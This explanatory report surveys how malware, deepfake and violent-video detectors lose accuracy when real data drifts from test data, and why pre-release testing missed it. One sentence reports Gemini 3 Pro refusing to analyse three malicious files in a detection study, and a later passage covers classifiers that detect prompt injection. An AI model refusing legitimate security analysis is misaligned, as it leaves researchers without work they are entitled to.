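*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) describes three ways a malware family changes. The malware's developers fix bugs and add functions. The compilers and libraries they use also change, which alters the finished file even if their own code stays the same. Finally, they disguise files to get past detectors. Any of these changes, not only the disguise, can make a file look unfamiliar to a model. New families also appear.

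Legitimate software changes too. *DRMD* (2025), a study of Android malware detection, notes that developers keep adding features to harmless apps while malware authors imitate those apps more closely. If banking apps start using a phone function that previously only malware used, an old model may flag them. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. A 2023 analysis of Android malware by Chow and colleagues, cited by Kalný and colleagues, found that changes in harmless apps had very little effect on performance. Later results on Windows files suggest a larger effect, at least on false alarms.

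### Training on the future

For years, researchers commonly tested malware detectors by mixing files from several years, training on most of them and testing on the rest. A detector tested this way on malware from 2015 may already have learned from a 2016 version of the same program. The scores were too high because a detector in real use can't be trained on files that don't exist yet.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much too high. They collected 129,728 Android apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016, of which 12,735 were malware, and set three rules for a realistic test:

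1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. The malware and the harmless files must come from the same period. Otherwise a model may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by spotting an Android function that did not exist when the malware was written.
3. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers used 10%.

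They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or the detection rate is low. A detector with 90% precision and a 10% detection rate has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.50.

The table shows the F1 scores of two well-known research detectors on test sets with 10% malware. DREBIN looks for individual features in an app's code, such as web addresses, while MaMaDroid looks at which functions call which others.

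| Test design | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| All three years mixed together | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row follows all three rules. Averaged over the two test years, DREBIN caught 48% of the malware and MaMaDroid caught 20%, while about three quarters of the apps they flagged were malware. An analyst who checked only the flagged apps would have seen little wrong with either detector.

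The third rule, that the test set should contain a realistic share of malware, matters as much as the first two. When the researchers trained MaMaDroid on a set that was 90% malware, its F1 score was 0.30 on a realistic test set and 0.96 on one that was also 90% malware. A program that flagged every app would score 0.18 on the first and 0.95 on the second, so the 0.96 is almost no evidence of the detector's ability. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 score of up to 0.99, using a set that was 86% malware.

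Pendlebury and colleagues included their own earlier work among the studies with unrealistic tests. Their results are strong evidence that mixing dates inflates scores, but weaker evidence about commercial products, because nobody updated these detectors during the two test years. The last three months also had fewer apps, which contributed to the final drop.

### One number for two years

A single F1 score for the whole test period hides the decline, so Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a measure called area under time (AUT). The tester calculates a score for each period, such as a month, and finds the area under the line that joins them. For scores *f*₁ to *f*ₙ in *n* equal periods,

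AUT = [(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 + (*f*₂ + *f*₃)/2 + … + (*f*ₙ₋₁ + *f*ₙ)/2] / (*n* − 1)

Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive periods. The average of the first two is 0.8 and the average of the last two is 0.6, so the AUT is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7.

A detector that scored 0.7 in every period would have the same AUT. A company that retrains its model after each period should prefer the detector that starts at 0.9, while a company that rarely retrains might prefer the steady detector. AUT also gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 produce an AUT of 0.75, although their average is 0.7. A buyer therefore also needs the individual scores, especially the latest.

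In the TESSERACT experiments, a deep learning detector had the highest AUT over the two years, at 0.64, but DREBIN did better for the first few months. The best choice depended on how soon the owner would retrain the detector.

### Luck, app stores and unreliable dates

Even tests that follow all three rules can give different results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested five Android detectors on two datasets that followed the rules and covered the same years, 2014 to 2018. All five scored higher on one dataset than on the other.

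One reason was what Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. They trained each detector on one year of data and tested it on the next, then repeated this for later years. On the harder dataset, a detector called MalScan had AUTs of 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. It beat DREBIN only in the last test, so reporting that test alone would have wrongly ranked MalScan above DREBIN. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the average and the spread over several starting dates. DREBIN averaged 0.72 (standard deviation 0.06), and MalScan averaged 0.56 (standard deviation 0.16).

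The source of the apps also mattered. DREBIN had an F1 of 0.78 when the researchers trained and tested it on apps from Google Play, but only 0.27 when they tested the same model on apps from other stores. In another experiment, they took malware from one source and harmless apps from another, and DREBIN scored 0.90. When they swapped the two sources in the test set, its score fell to 0.08, because it had mostly learned to recognise where an app came from. Chow and colleagues also surveyed published Android datasets and found that 95% broke at least three of the researchers' five recommendations.

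Training only on past files also requires knowing how old each file is. Windows programs contain a build date, but Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, found that it often disagrees with the date the file was first submitted to the scanning website VirusTotal. This was about as common in harmless files as in malware. Attackers falsify build dates, but some legitimate developers also replace them so that repeated builds produce identical files. Raff and Kapoor tried to estimate the submission dates with machine learning, but none of their models could put the files in a useful order.

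Submission dates are better but imperfect. Raff and Kapoor, who work at the security company CrowdStrike, know of files that have existed for months or years without ever reaching any such service. If an old file is first submitted during the test period, testers will count it as new even though the model may have trained on closely related files, which would make the test too easy.

### What newer files show

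Over a few months, the decline can be small. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024, in six formats including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. They trained a standard model on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. It detected 94.5% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, and they concluded that it performed well despite several weeks of drift.

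Joyce and colleagues found that the model did worse on 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were missing from its training data. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and detection rate over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.997 on the full test set and 0.899 on the new families. Part of that drop comes from the base rate, since malware made up half of the full test set but less than 1% of the set used to test the new families.

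A separate set of 6,315 malicious files is better evidence of a weakness. None of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus products detected these files at first. On this set, the model's area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) also fell, from 0.997 to 0.954. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. The labels come from later scans by the same products, so malware that all of them still missed counts as harmless.

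*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) followed a model for longer, using BODMAS, a dataset of Windows files that covers 14 months. The researchers trained the model on the first three months, set its threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, and left both unchanged. The false positive rate later reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. ROC-AUC never fell below 0.9986, so anyone who checked only that number would have missed the increase. For a company that scans a million harmless files a day, a rise from 0.1% to 0.62% means 6,200 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

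Changes in malware can't have caused that increase, because the false positive rate depends only on harmless files. Malware families that the model had never seen grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The model detected 70% to 96% of malware from these new families, compared with 97% to 99% from known ones. As long as most malware belongs to known families, the overall detection rate stays high even though the model misses more of the malware from new ones.

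### When to retrain

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on recent files. In the BODMAS experiment, monthly retraining raised the detection rate in the last two months from 96.2% to 99.5% and kept the false positive rate below 0.2% in every month but one. But *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the original Android study, found that even retrained detectors may perform inconsistently over time.

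A company can retrain on a fixed schedule or wait for a drift detector, a program that raises an alarm when new files no longer resemble older ones. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared these approaches in 400 experiments. They arranged Android malware by date in batches of 50 files and tried three drift detectors:

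- A one-class model learns what most files in a batch look like, then checks whether the share of outliers changes in the next batch.
- A clustering method groups similar files and checks whether the groups become more or less distinct.
- A statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy estimates whether two batches could have come from the same source.

The table gives average results for a small neural network, which was the most accurate of the four model types when the researchers retrained at every batch.

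| When the researchers retrained | Accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| At every batch | 96.7% | None |
| On an alarm from the one-class model | 94.9% | About 65% |
| On an alarm from the clustering method | 94.8% | About 58% |
| On an alarm from the statistical test | 93.8% | About 69% |

Retraining after an alarm preserved most of the benefit for less than half the work. But the experiments were much easier than real malware detection. The models only had to tell two malware families apart, not malware from harmless software, and only one family in each experiment changed. The researchers also tuned the models on the test files, and they describe the results as an upper bound, not what a realistic procedure would achieve. Most importantly, they sorted the files by family before looking for drift. A company could do that only if it had already identified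 the files, which is the step that takes the most work.

Drift detectors of this kind look only at the files themselves. Counting the model's mistakes would be more direct, but Kalný and colleagues point out that the true labels usually arrive late. They tried another indirect signal on EMBER2024, comparing the rules that simple models learned in successive periods. Only one version of the method gave a signal that tended to coincide with falling accuracy for every pair of families, and no method was best for all pairs. They dated the files by build date and discarded about 10% as inconsistent, but some of the remaining files may still have been in the wrong period. On this evidence, a company would be unwise to rely on any single drift alarm. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* recommends tracking how often the detector raises an alarm, which is simple to add.

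### The cost of labels

A new file can be used for ordinary retraining only after someone has determined whether it is malicious. Experts can take the file apart by hand or run it in a sandbox and study what it does, but both methods are slow. *DRMD* cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google Play and that an average company can review about 80 files a day by hand. At those rates, the company could label 0.8% of the apps.

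When people can label only a few files, active learning sends them the ones the model is least certain about. Pendlebury and colleagues tested this on their 2015 and 2016 apps, retraining every month. The table shows the AUT for each labelling budget and the time one company would need to label the files at 80 a day.

| Share of apps labelled | Labels over two years | Days of work | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
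|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 225 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave DREBIN more than half of the improvement it got from labelling all of them. Beyond 25%, extra labels made almost no difference. However, active learning won't select a new kind of malware for review if the model classifies it as harmless with high confidence. Adding a few randomly chosen files to the review queue would give analysts some chance of finding such mistakes.

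Another option is to quarantine uncertain apps instead of classifying them immediately. This raised DREBIN's AUT to 0.72 without any new labels, but it left 10,283 apps for someone to check. MaMaDroid's AUT fell to 0.28, so quarantine helps only if the model's uncertainty reliably predicts its mistakes.

Antivirus verdicts are a cheaper source of labels, but they change. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that VirusTotal verdicts take about a year to settle, so they chose older apps. A company that retrains every month can't wait that long, so some of its newest labels will be wrong.

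*CITADEL* (2025) is designed to reduce the need for labels by also learning from unlabelled Android apps. It adapts a method that treats a model's confident predictions as provisional labels. The model can then train on far more data, but a confident mistake about a new malware family could enter the training set as if it were correct. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of Android malware covering 12 years, found that long-term changes in malware weakened detectors and also challenged the methods meant to adapt them.

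### Can language models avoid drift?

The Cylance bypass showed that attackers can change how a file looks without changing what it does, so a detector that judges behaviour should stay accurate for longer. Sandbox reports describe a program's behaviour, but they are long and irregularly formatted, which makes them awkward for older models to process. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to read these reports.

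Gemini judged 1,000 reports directly and caught 96% of the malware, but it flagged 8.8% of the harmless files, far too many for practical use, and refused to analyse three of the malicious files. The researchers then had Gemini write detection rules based on malware from the first month of BODMAS. They discarded rules that didn't work properly or that flagged any harmless file from that month, which left 8,648 of 13,998. The finished system, Trident, takes a majority vote among these rules, Gemini's reading of the report and a conventional model that analyses the file. The table gives averages over all months.

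| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model, never updated | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Conventional model, updated monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Behaviour rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Trident, never updated | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Over a year, the conventional model's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's stayed at 0.975. The model in the other BODMAS study declined less and still caught 96.2% of malware in the last two months. Saul and colleagues trained their conventional model on one month of data instead of three and left out files without behaviour reports, which may explain some of the difference.

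Trident's steady performance is harder to interpret, because the test malware dates from 2019 and 2020 and Gemini 3 Pro is years newer. Gemini wrote all the detection rules from first-month files, but it may have already learned about the test malware families from security reports. If so, the test breaks the rule about training only on the past. A test on malware newer than Gemini would settle the question.

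The same doubt applies to two systems that use language-model agents to examine Android apps. *Moirae* (2026) reports accuracy between about 87% and 92% on apps from each year between 2017 and 2021, while a conventional detector called CL-Malware fell from 92% to 62%. *MARD* (2026) reports an F1 score above 0.84 for the same years, but CL-Malware's 2021 accuracy in that study was 71%, not 62%. The size of a new system's advantage therefore depends partly on how its developers set up the comparison.

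Moirae's accuracy was 90.7% in 2021, but it detected only about 77% of the malware that year. The researchers explain that some malware acts only under certain conditions, which may not occur while the system is monitoring it.

### When attackers add to the drift

Most of these studies measured drift in collected malware but didn't test attacks aimed at the updated model. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, examined a detector designed to adapt to new malware with few labels. Without extra defences, it was vulnerable to both kinds of evasion they tried. Training it on examples altered by one kind of attack made that attack much less successful but gave no protection against the other. One form of this training also made the detector much worse at catching ordinary malware. Keeping a detector up to date therefore doesn't make it resistant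 to evasion, and a vendor that says its model is hardened should name the attacks it tested.

Drift detectors can add some protection. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on a malware classifier and a drift detector working together. The two respond to different properties of a file, so a change that got a file past the classifier did not always get it past the drift detector, and an analyst could still catch it. But this works only if an analyst reviews the file. In most of the experiments, analysts checked the 500 most unusual files, about 8% of the Windows files in the test month. A company that can review only 80 of 10,000 files a day would check 0.8%, a tenth of that share.

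## Where else did systems fail because real conditions differed from the test data?

Malware detectors lose accuracy over months as malware changes. An experimental US Air Force program performed well until it received data from a different sensor, then gave mostly wrong answers.

### The missile detector that was "confidently wrong"

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an Air Force targeting AI that became less accurate when its sensor data changed. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the AI first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above.

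The 90% in the article's title is the program's own confidence in its answers, not a measured accuracy. Nobody published its accuracy under the original conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown. An operator who trusted the program's confidence would have expected one answer in ten to be wrong, but about three in four were. Low confidence might have prompted someone to check the image.

The public account omits almost all other details of the test, including the names of the program and the sensors, the number of images, and whether the errors were missed missiles or false alarms. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so outsiders can't tell which change caused the failure. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test of an experimental program, not its use in combat.

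Simpson blamed the training data. A company that builds driverless cars can fill gaps in its data by filming more pedestrians from more angles, but an air force can't easily do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles. Some researchers therefore generate artificial training images from real ones. These can supply missing angles, but a model trained on them may still do badly if the real missile looks different from above than it does in the artificial images.

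### Deepfakes from outside the laboratory

The public record is much better for deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered with AI. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used test material from people who doubted something they had seen online. Most of it reached the researchers through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service that journalists and fact-checkers began using in April 2024 and the public began using that September. The researchers also added posts from X that other users had flagged as possibly manipulated.

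The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages and from 88 websites. Seven people labelled it by looking for original sources, reading fact-checks and examining the material for signs of AI. They left out any item they couldn't decide on.

The table gives the AUC scores of nine open-source detectors on this material and on the test sets from their original publications. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

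| Detector | Material | Original tests | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Images | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Chandra and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The audio and image figures match the table, but the table's video scores fell by only about 41%. These percentages understate the damage, because a detector whose score drops by half, from 1 to 0.5, can no longer tell real from fake at all.

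Newer generators are only part of the explanation. People tended to submit material that they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection has more hard cases, both real and fake, than an ordinary social media feed. The older test sets were easier than an ordinary feed and included some fakes that anyone could spot.

When the researchers trained the detectors on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest, the AUC of the audio detector AASIST rose from 0.43 to 0.91, and that of the video detector GenConViT rose from 0.63 to 0.82. This suggests that most of the audio failure came from old training data rather than the design of the detectors. The image detectors barely improved, perhaps because they had too few new images to learn from.

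Some video errors also survived retraining. Before retraining, two of the detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator. Retraining cut that gap to about 5%. But for videos in which someone had altered an object or a body instead of a face, the gap grew from 17% to 35%. Most video detectors look for altered faces, and new examples can't help much if the detector doesn't analyze the part of the picture that changed.

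### How commercial tools and experts compared

Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial models, using the versions available in December 2024. Their contracts with the suppliers prevented them from saying which model got which score. The best video model was 78% accurate and the best audio model 89%. On images, one leading model was 82% accurate and another 86%. When the first flagged an image as fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

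The researchers estimate that human experts would be at least 90% accurate, which no commercial model was. They didn't test any experts, but based the estimate on a recheck of a tenth of the material, in which the head of the labelling team disagreed with colleagues on 7% to 9% of it. This comparison favours the humans, because two reviewers can make the same mistake and these reviewers, unlike the detectors, could search the web for the original. The audio comparison favours the detectors, because when labellers couldn't trace a clip, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors did, so the labels partly repeat the detectors' own results.

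The gap between commercial and open-source tools was also smaller than it first seemed. UFD, a simple image detector, had flagged 99.9% of the fakes and 99% of the real images as fake, so its 63% accuracy was about what a program would score by flagging everything. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reported 81% accuracy with the same basic approach.

### Where detectors stand in 2025 and 2026

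Newer detectors still become outdated quickly. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) built one with an AUC above 0.998 on current deepfakes, but its detection rate fell by more than 30% on fakes made with techniques from six months later (*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*).

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent detectors on short clips of people speaking in public, with fakes made by seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. The best had an AUC of 0.70, and another scored 0.50, down from 0.94 on a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces. Commercial tools, which the study didn't test, may well train on newer data.

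Adding newer training data had unpredictable effects. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one Tencent generator, its average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82. Its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on clips from the generator Grok Imagine but stayed at about 0.70 on clips from Kling. Retraining on a different generator's clips lowered the average to 0.72.

A company can also keep collecting new fakes. BitMind runs a contest in which some participants make deepfakes and others try to detect them, and it uses the results to update its detector. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) tested three versions of the detector on videos from recent generators. AUC rose from 0.86 for the November 2025 version to 0.94 for the April 2026 version. The later versions had trained on other clips from those generators, so the test measures how fast BitMind catches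 up with new generators rather than how well its detector handles ones it hasn't trained on.

Miyachi and Uys also tested the April version on fakes that contestants made more than two months after its release. It caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos, but the test included no real media, so it couldn't measure the false alarm rate. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, whose fakes were by then two years old, the product caught 58% of fake images and 24% of fake videos when the threshold was set to flag 1% of real items. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, but they published the weak figures along with the strong ones, which makes their account more credible than most vendors' claims.

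Independent tests of named products give very different results depending on the material. In September 2025, *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial tools on political images and videos that had circulated on social media. Reality Defender missed about 6% of the fake images. Hive missed 18.5% of the fake images and 66% of the fake videos. (The paper's text describes the 66% as real videos that Hive called fake, but it must be the miss rate, because a program that calls everything fake scores zero on the same measure.) About 82% of the videos were fake, and all three commercial video tools were less accurate than a program that labelled every video fake.

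*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 images chosen for their difficulty, 79 of which are fake. The table gives results at a threshold of 0.5.

| Tool | Fakes caught | Real images flagged, out of 21 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 | 0.89 |
| TruthScan | 35% | 0 | 0.92 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0 | 0.70 |

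Hive caught more than four fifths of the fake images in the political collection but less than a third here. The high AUCs of Hive and TruthScan suggest that a lower threshold would have caught many of the fakes they missed. But the sample is too small to choose a threshold with, because a tool that flags none of 21 real images could still have a false positive rate of 13%.

People don't reliably compensate for the software's failures. In the DF26 study, student volunteers watched five-second clips without sound and recognised 52.6% of the fakes. They labelled only 24% of the real clips fake, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, and the researchers' description of the result as close to chance is too harsh. However, the volunteers labelled just 25% of one generator's clips fake, about the same as for real footage. Several detectors did comparatively well on those clips, with AUCs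 of about 0.8, so people and software can fail on different fakes.

Less is known about how well detectors work on current audio deepfakes. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that the main audio benchmarks, including Deepfake-Eval-2024, contain nothing from the newest speech generators of 2024 and 2025. The 89% accuracy figure for the best commercial audio model may therefore be out of date.

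### What Facebook's software missed in Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast one of the attacks on Facebook Live. His camera showed the shooting in full, unlike the cafeteria camera at Antioch, but Facebook's software did not flag the broadcast.

Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, gave the company's explanation in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019). He wrote that the software needs many thousands of examples to learn a type of content, and that attacks like this are rare. He added that a detector might also flag thousands of live-streamed video games, and that reviewers could then miss a real attack among them. Quartz reported that Facebook later said, more specifically, that it had lacked first-person footage of such events. Viewpoint was therefore part of the problem, as it was for the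 Air Force program.

Facebook's concern about video games is plausible, but the company gave no figures. Rosen said there were millions of live broadcasts a day. For every million, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms, and a rate of 1% would produce 10,000. Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers, who could probably have checked the 1,000, though perhaps not within the first minutes of a broadcast.

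User reporting, the other safeguard, also failed. Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live, and none of them reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook prioritized reports about recently ended broadcasts only if they concerned suicide, so this one went through a different procedure. The company removed the video after the New Zealand police contacted it.

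A former employee later disclosed an internal Facebook document from June 2019. Drawing on it, Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* reports that the broadcast had scored relatively low on Facebook's detector for graphic violence, and that the company's systems could recognise violations only after five minutes of a broadcast. Facebook then trained the systems on police body-camera footage, military videos, recreational shooting and simulations. According to the document, this cut the time needed to flag a shooting to about 12 seconds.

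The 12-second figure measures speed, not detection rate, and Gizmodo reports no figures for misses or false alarms. It does report that the software later failed to flag a broadcast of the 2020 shooting of David Dorn, a retired police chief, and, a few months after that, a man's stream of the shooting of his girlfriend. *Facebook to use Met Police firearms videos to detect live-streamed terror attacks* (Baynes, 2019) reports that London's Metropolitan Police agreed in September 2019 to supply more footage from firearms training.

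Facebook also made changes that didn't depend on better recognition. It let users report violence or terrorism with one click, and it barred anyone who posted especially serious material from live streaming for 30 days.

A separate system, which compares uploads with known videos, blocked 1.2 million copies at upload in the first 24 hours. Facebook removed another 300,000 after people had posted them, so the system caught 80% of the copies that Facebook found. The company identified more than 800 visibly different versions. Some people had edited the video to evade the system, while others had simply filmed a screen with a phone, which also changed the picture. Facebook responded by matching the soundtrack as well.

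### Which shifts could developers have foreseen?

The change of viewpoint was the easiest to foresee. An air force knows which sensors it flies and the angles they view the ground from, so developers could have listed the overhead view before training began. They might not have had enough overhead images for training, but testing requires far fewer. A program that was truly 90% accurate would get ten or fewer of 20 images right less than once in 100,000 tests, so 20 images would almost certainly have been enough to expose a program that was right a quarter of the time. The Air Force deserves some credit for finding the fault while the program was still experimental.

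In 2019, developers of deepfake detectors could foresee that new generators would appear, but not what traces a generator released in 2026 would leave. They could still have trained a detector on older generators and tested it on the newest ones available to estimate how much performance it might lose after release. The estimate would be rough, since the same retrained detector did very well on Grok's clips and poorly on Kling's. Concept drift in malware is similar, because developers know that new families will appear but not what they will look like.

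Facebook could have foreseen an event like the Christchurch broadcast, because people had already streamed killings on Facebook Live. The software missed the video because there were too few examples to train it on. That shortage doesn't explain why Facebook hadn't looked for substitutes sooner, since police body camera and military footage existed before the attack, and the company later assembled a training set from such material in about three months.

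Facebook could not have known how often its software would catch a real attack. Even a detector that caught five out of five real broadcasts could have a true detection rate as low as 55%. Staged footage allows much larger tests, but a police exercise may differ from a real attack in ways that affect the software's performance.

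## Why did testing before release not catch these faults?

Some of these tools did well in tests that were easier than the tasks they later failed at. MaMaDroid's developers reported an F1 score of up to 0.99, and the Air Force program performed well on data from its first sensor.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers for ten common faults of this kind. The papers came from ten years of the four leading academic security conferences and covered malware, network intrusion, software vulnerabilities and other subjects. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third. The reviewers found at least three of the ten faults in every paper. The sample included TESSERACT, which had exposed unrealistic tests of malware detectors, and three of TESSERACT's researchers helped write the review.

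### Ten pitfalls in 30 papers

*Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the study, gives the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present. The table converts those shares into numbers of papers.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data doesn't represent what the tool will meet in use | 18 |
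| Label errors | Some of the "correct" answers are wrong | 3 |
| Data snooping | Training draws on information that would not be available in practice | 17 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on a feature unrelated to the threat | 6 |
| Biased parameter selection | Developers use the test data to choose settings, such as the threshold | 3 |
| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody checks whether a simpler method would do as well | 6 |
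| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen score hides errors that matter in use | 10 |
| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers ignore how rare threats are when they interpret the score | 3 |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | Nobody tries the tool in realistic conditions or discusses its practical limits | 14 |
| Inappropriate threat model | The test ignores attacks on the model itself | 5 |

Including partial cases, sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and data snooping 73%. Threat models, performance measures and laboratory-only evaluation were each at least a partial problem in more than half. The papers discussed only 22% of these problems.

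The counts for these 30 papers may be too low, because reviewers gave the researchers the benefit of the doubt when a paper was unclear. But the sample is small and includes only academic research. Companies may test their products better or worse, and most don't publish enough detail for anyone to check.

Many of the researchers whose papers Arp and colleagues reviewed accepted the criticism. Of the 135 contacted, 49 replied, and on average they thought that 2.8 of the pitfalls might affect their own work. Those replies cover only 13 of the papers, and researchers who disliked the review may have been less likely to answer.

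### Learning where a file came from

Arp and colleagues repeated experiments with and without a pitfall to measure how much it can inflate a score. One experiment used AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps, about 80% of them from Google Play. But among apps that at least ten antivirus products flag, about 70% come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who ignores this difference will introduce sampling bias, because the harmless apps will come mostly from Google Play and the malware mostly from Chinese stores.

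The researchers trained two detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. They then replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. DREBIN's detection rate fell from 96% to 85%, so it missed about four times as much malware, and OPSEQS's fell from 88% to 73%. DREBIN's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because ten in every eleven apps were harmless.

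DREBIN had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from, as it did in Chow and colleagues' experiments. Google Play's web address was one of its five strongest signs that an app was harmless. This is a spurious correlation, because the address separated harmless apps from malicious ones in the biased sample but had nothing to do with whether an app was malicious.

Such clues can account for a large part of a score. Some programs try to identify a programmer from the style of their code, and researchers test them on entries to Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Contestants are in a hurry, so many paste their own template into every entry, including code that the entry never uses. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods dropped by 48%. The models had learned this easier clue even though the files also contained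 real evidence of style. When the models were retrained without the unused code, their accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level.

Newer tools have the same weakness. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 public datasets to train classifiers to recognise prompt injection and other malicious prompts. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, one classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.997. Fomin then tested the classifier on each dataset in turn after training it only on the others, and the ROC-AUC fell to 0.912. This means the classifier ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in about 88 of every 1,000 random pairs, instead of 3.

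Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a classifier could often get the answer right by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. This can't fully explain the gap, because Fomin also found a large gap on datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt.

### Wrong labels and missing information

A test compares a tool's verdicts with labels, so wrong labels distort the result. Wrong labels in the training data also damage the model itself. Arp and colleagues randomly reversed 9.7% of the labels in DREBIN's training data. The retrained detector still caught 94% of the malware, but its precision fell from 90% to 34%, so about two in three alarms were false.

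An automatic check found 84% of the reversed labels, and cleaning the data brought precision back to 89%. Real labelling errors may be harder to find, because they are rarely random. If every antivirus product misses the same new malware family, for example, the whole family will be labelled harmless and no single file will look mislabelled.

Arp and colleagues warn that leaving doubtful items out of a test makes it less representative, because the tool will have to handle such items in use. AWS's code benchmark and Deepfake-Eval-2024 both have this weakness.

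Developers can also make a label meaningless by discarding the information it depends on. Arp and colleagues tested VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerable code, on buffer errors, which include cases where a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold. Its preparation step cuts each piece of code to 50 tokens and replaces numbers with placeholders. In some samples this removes the size of the block or of the data, so nobody could tell from the remaining code whether the data fits.

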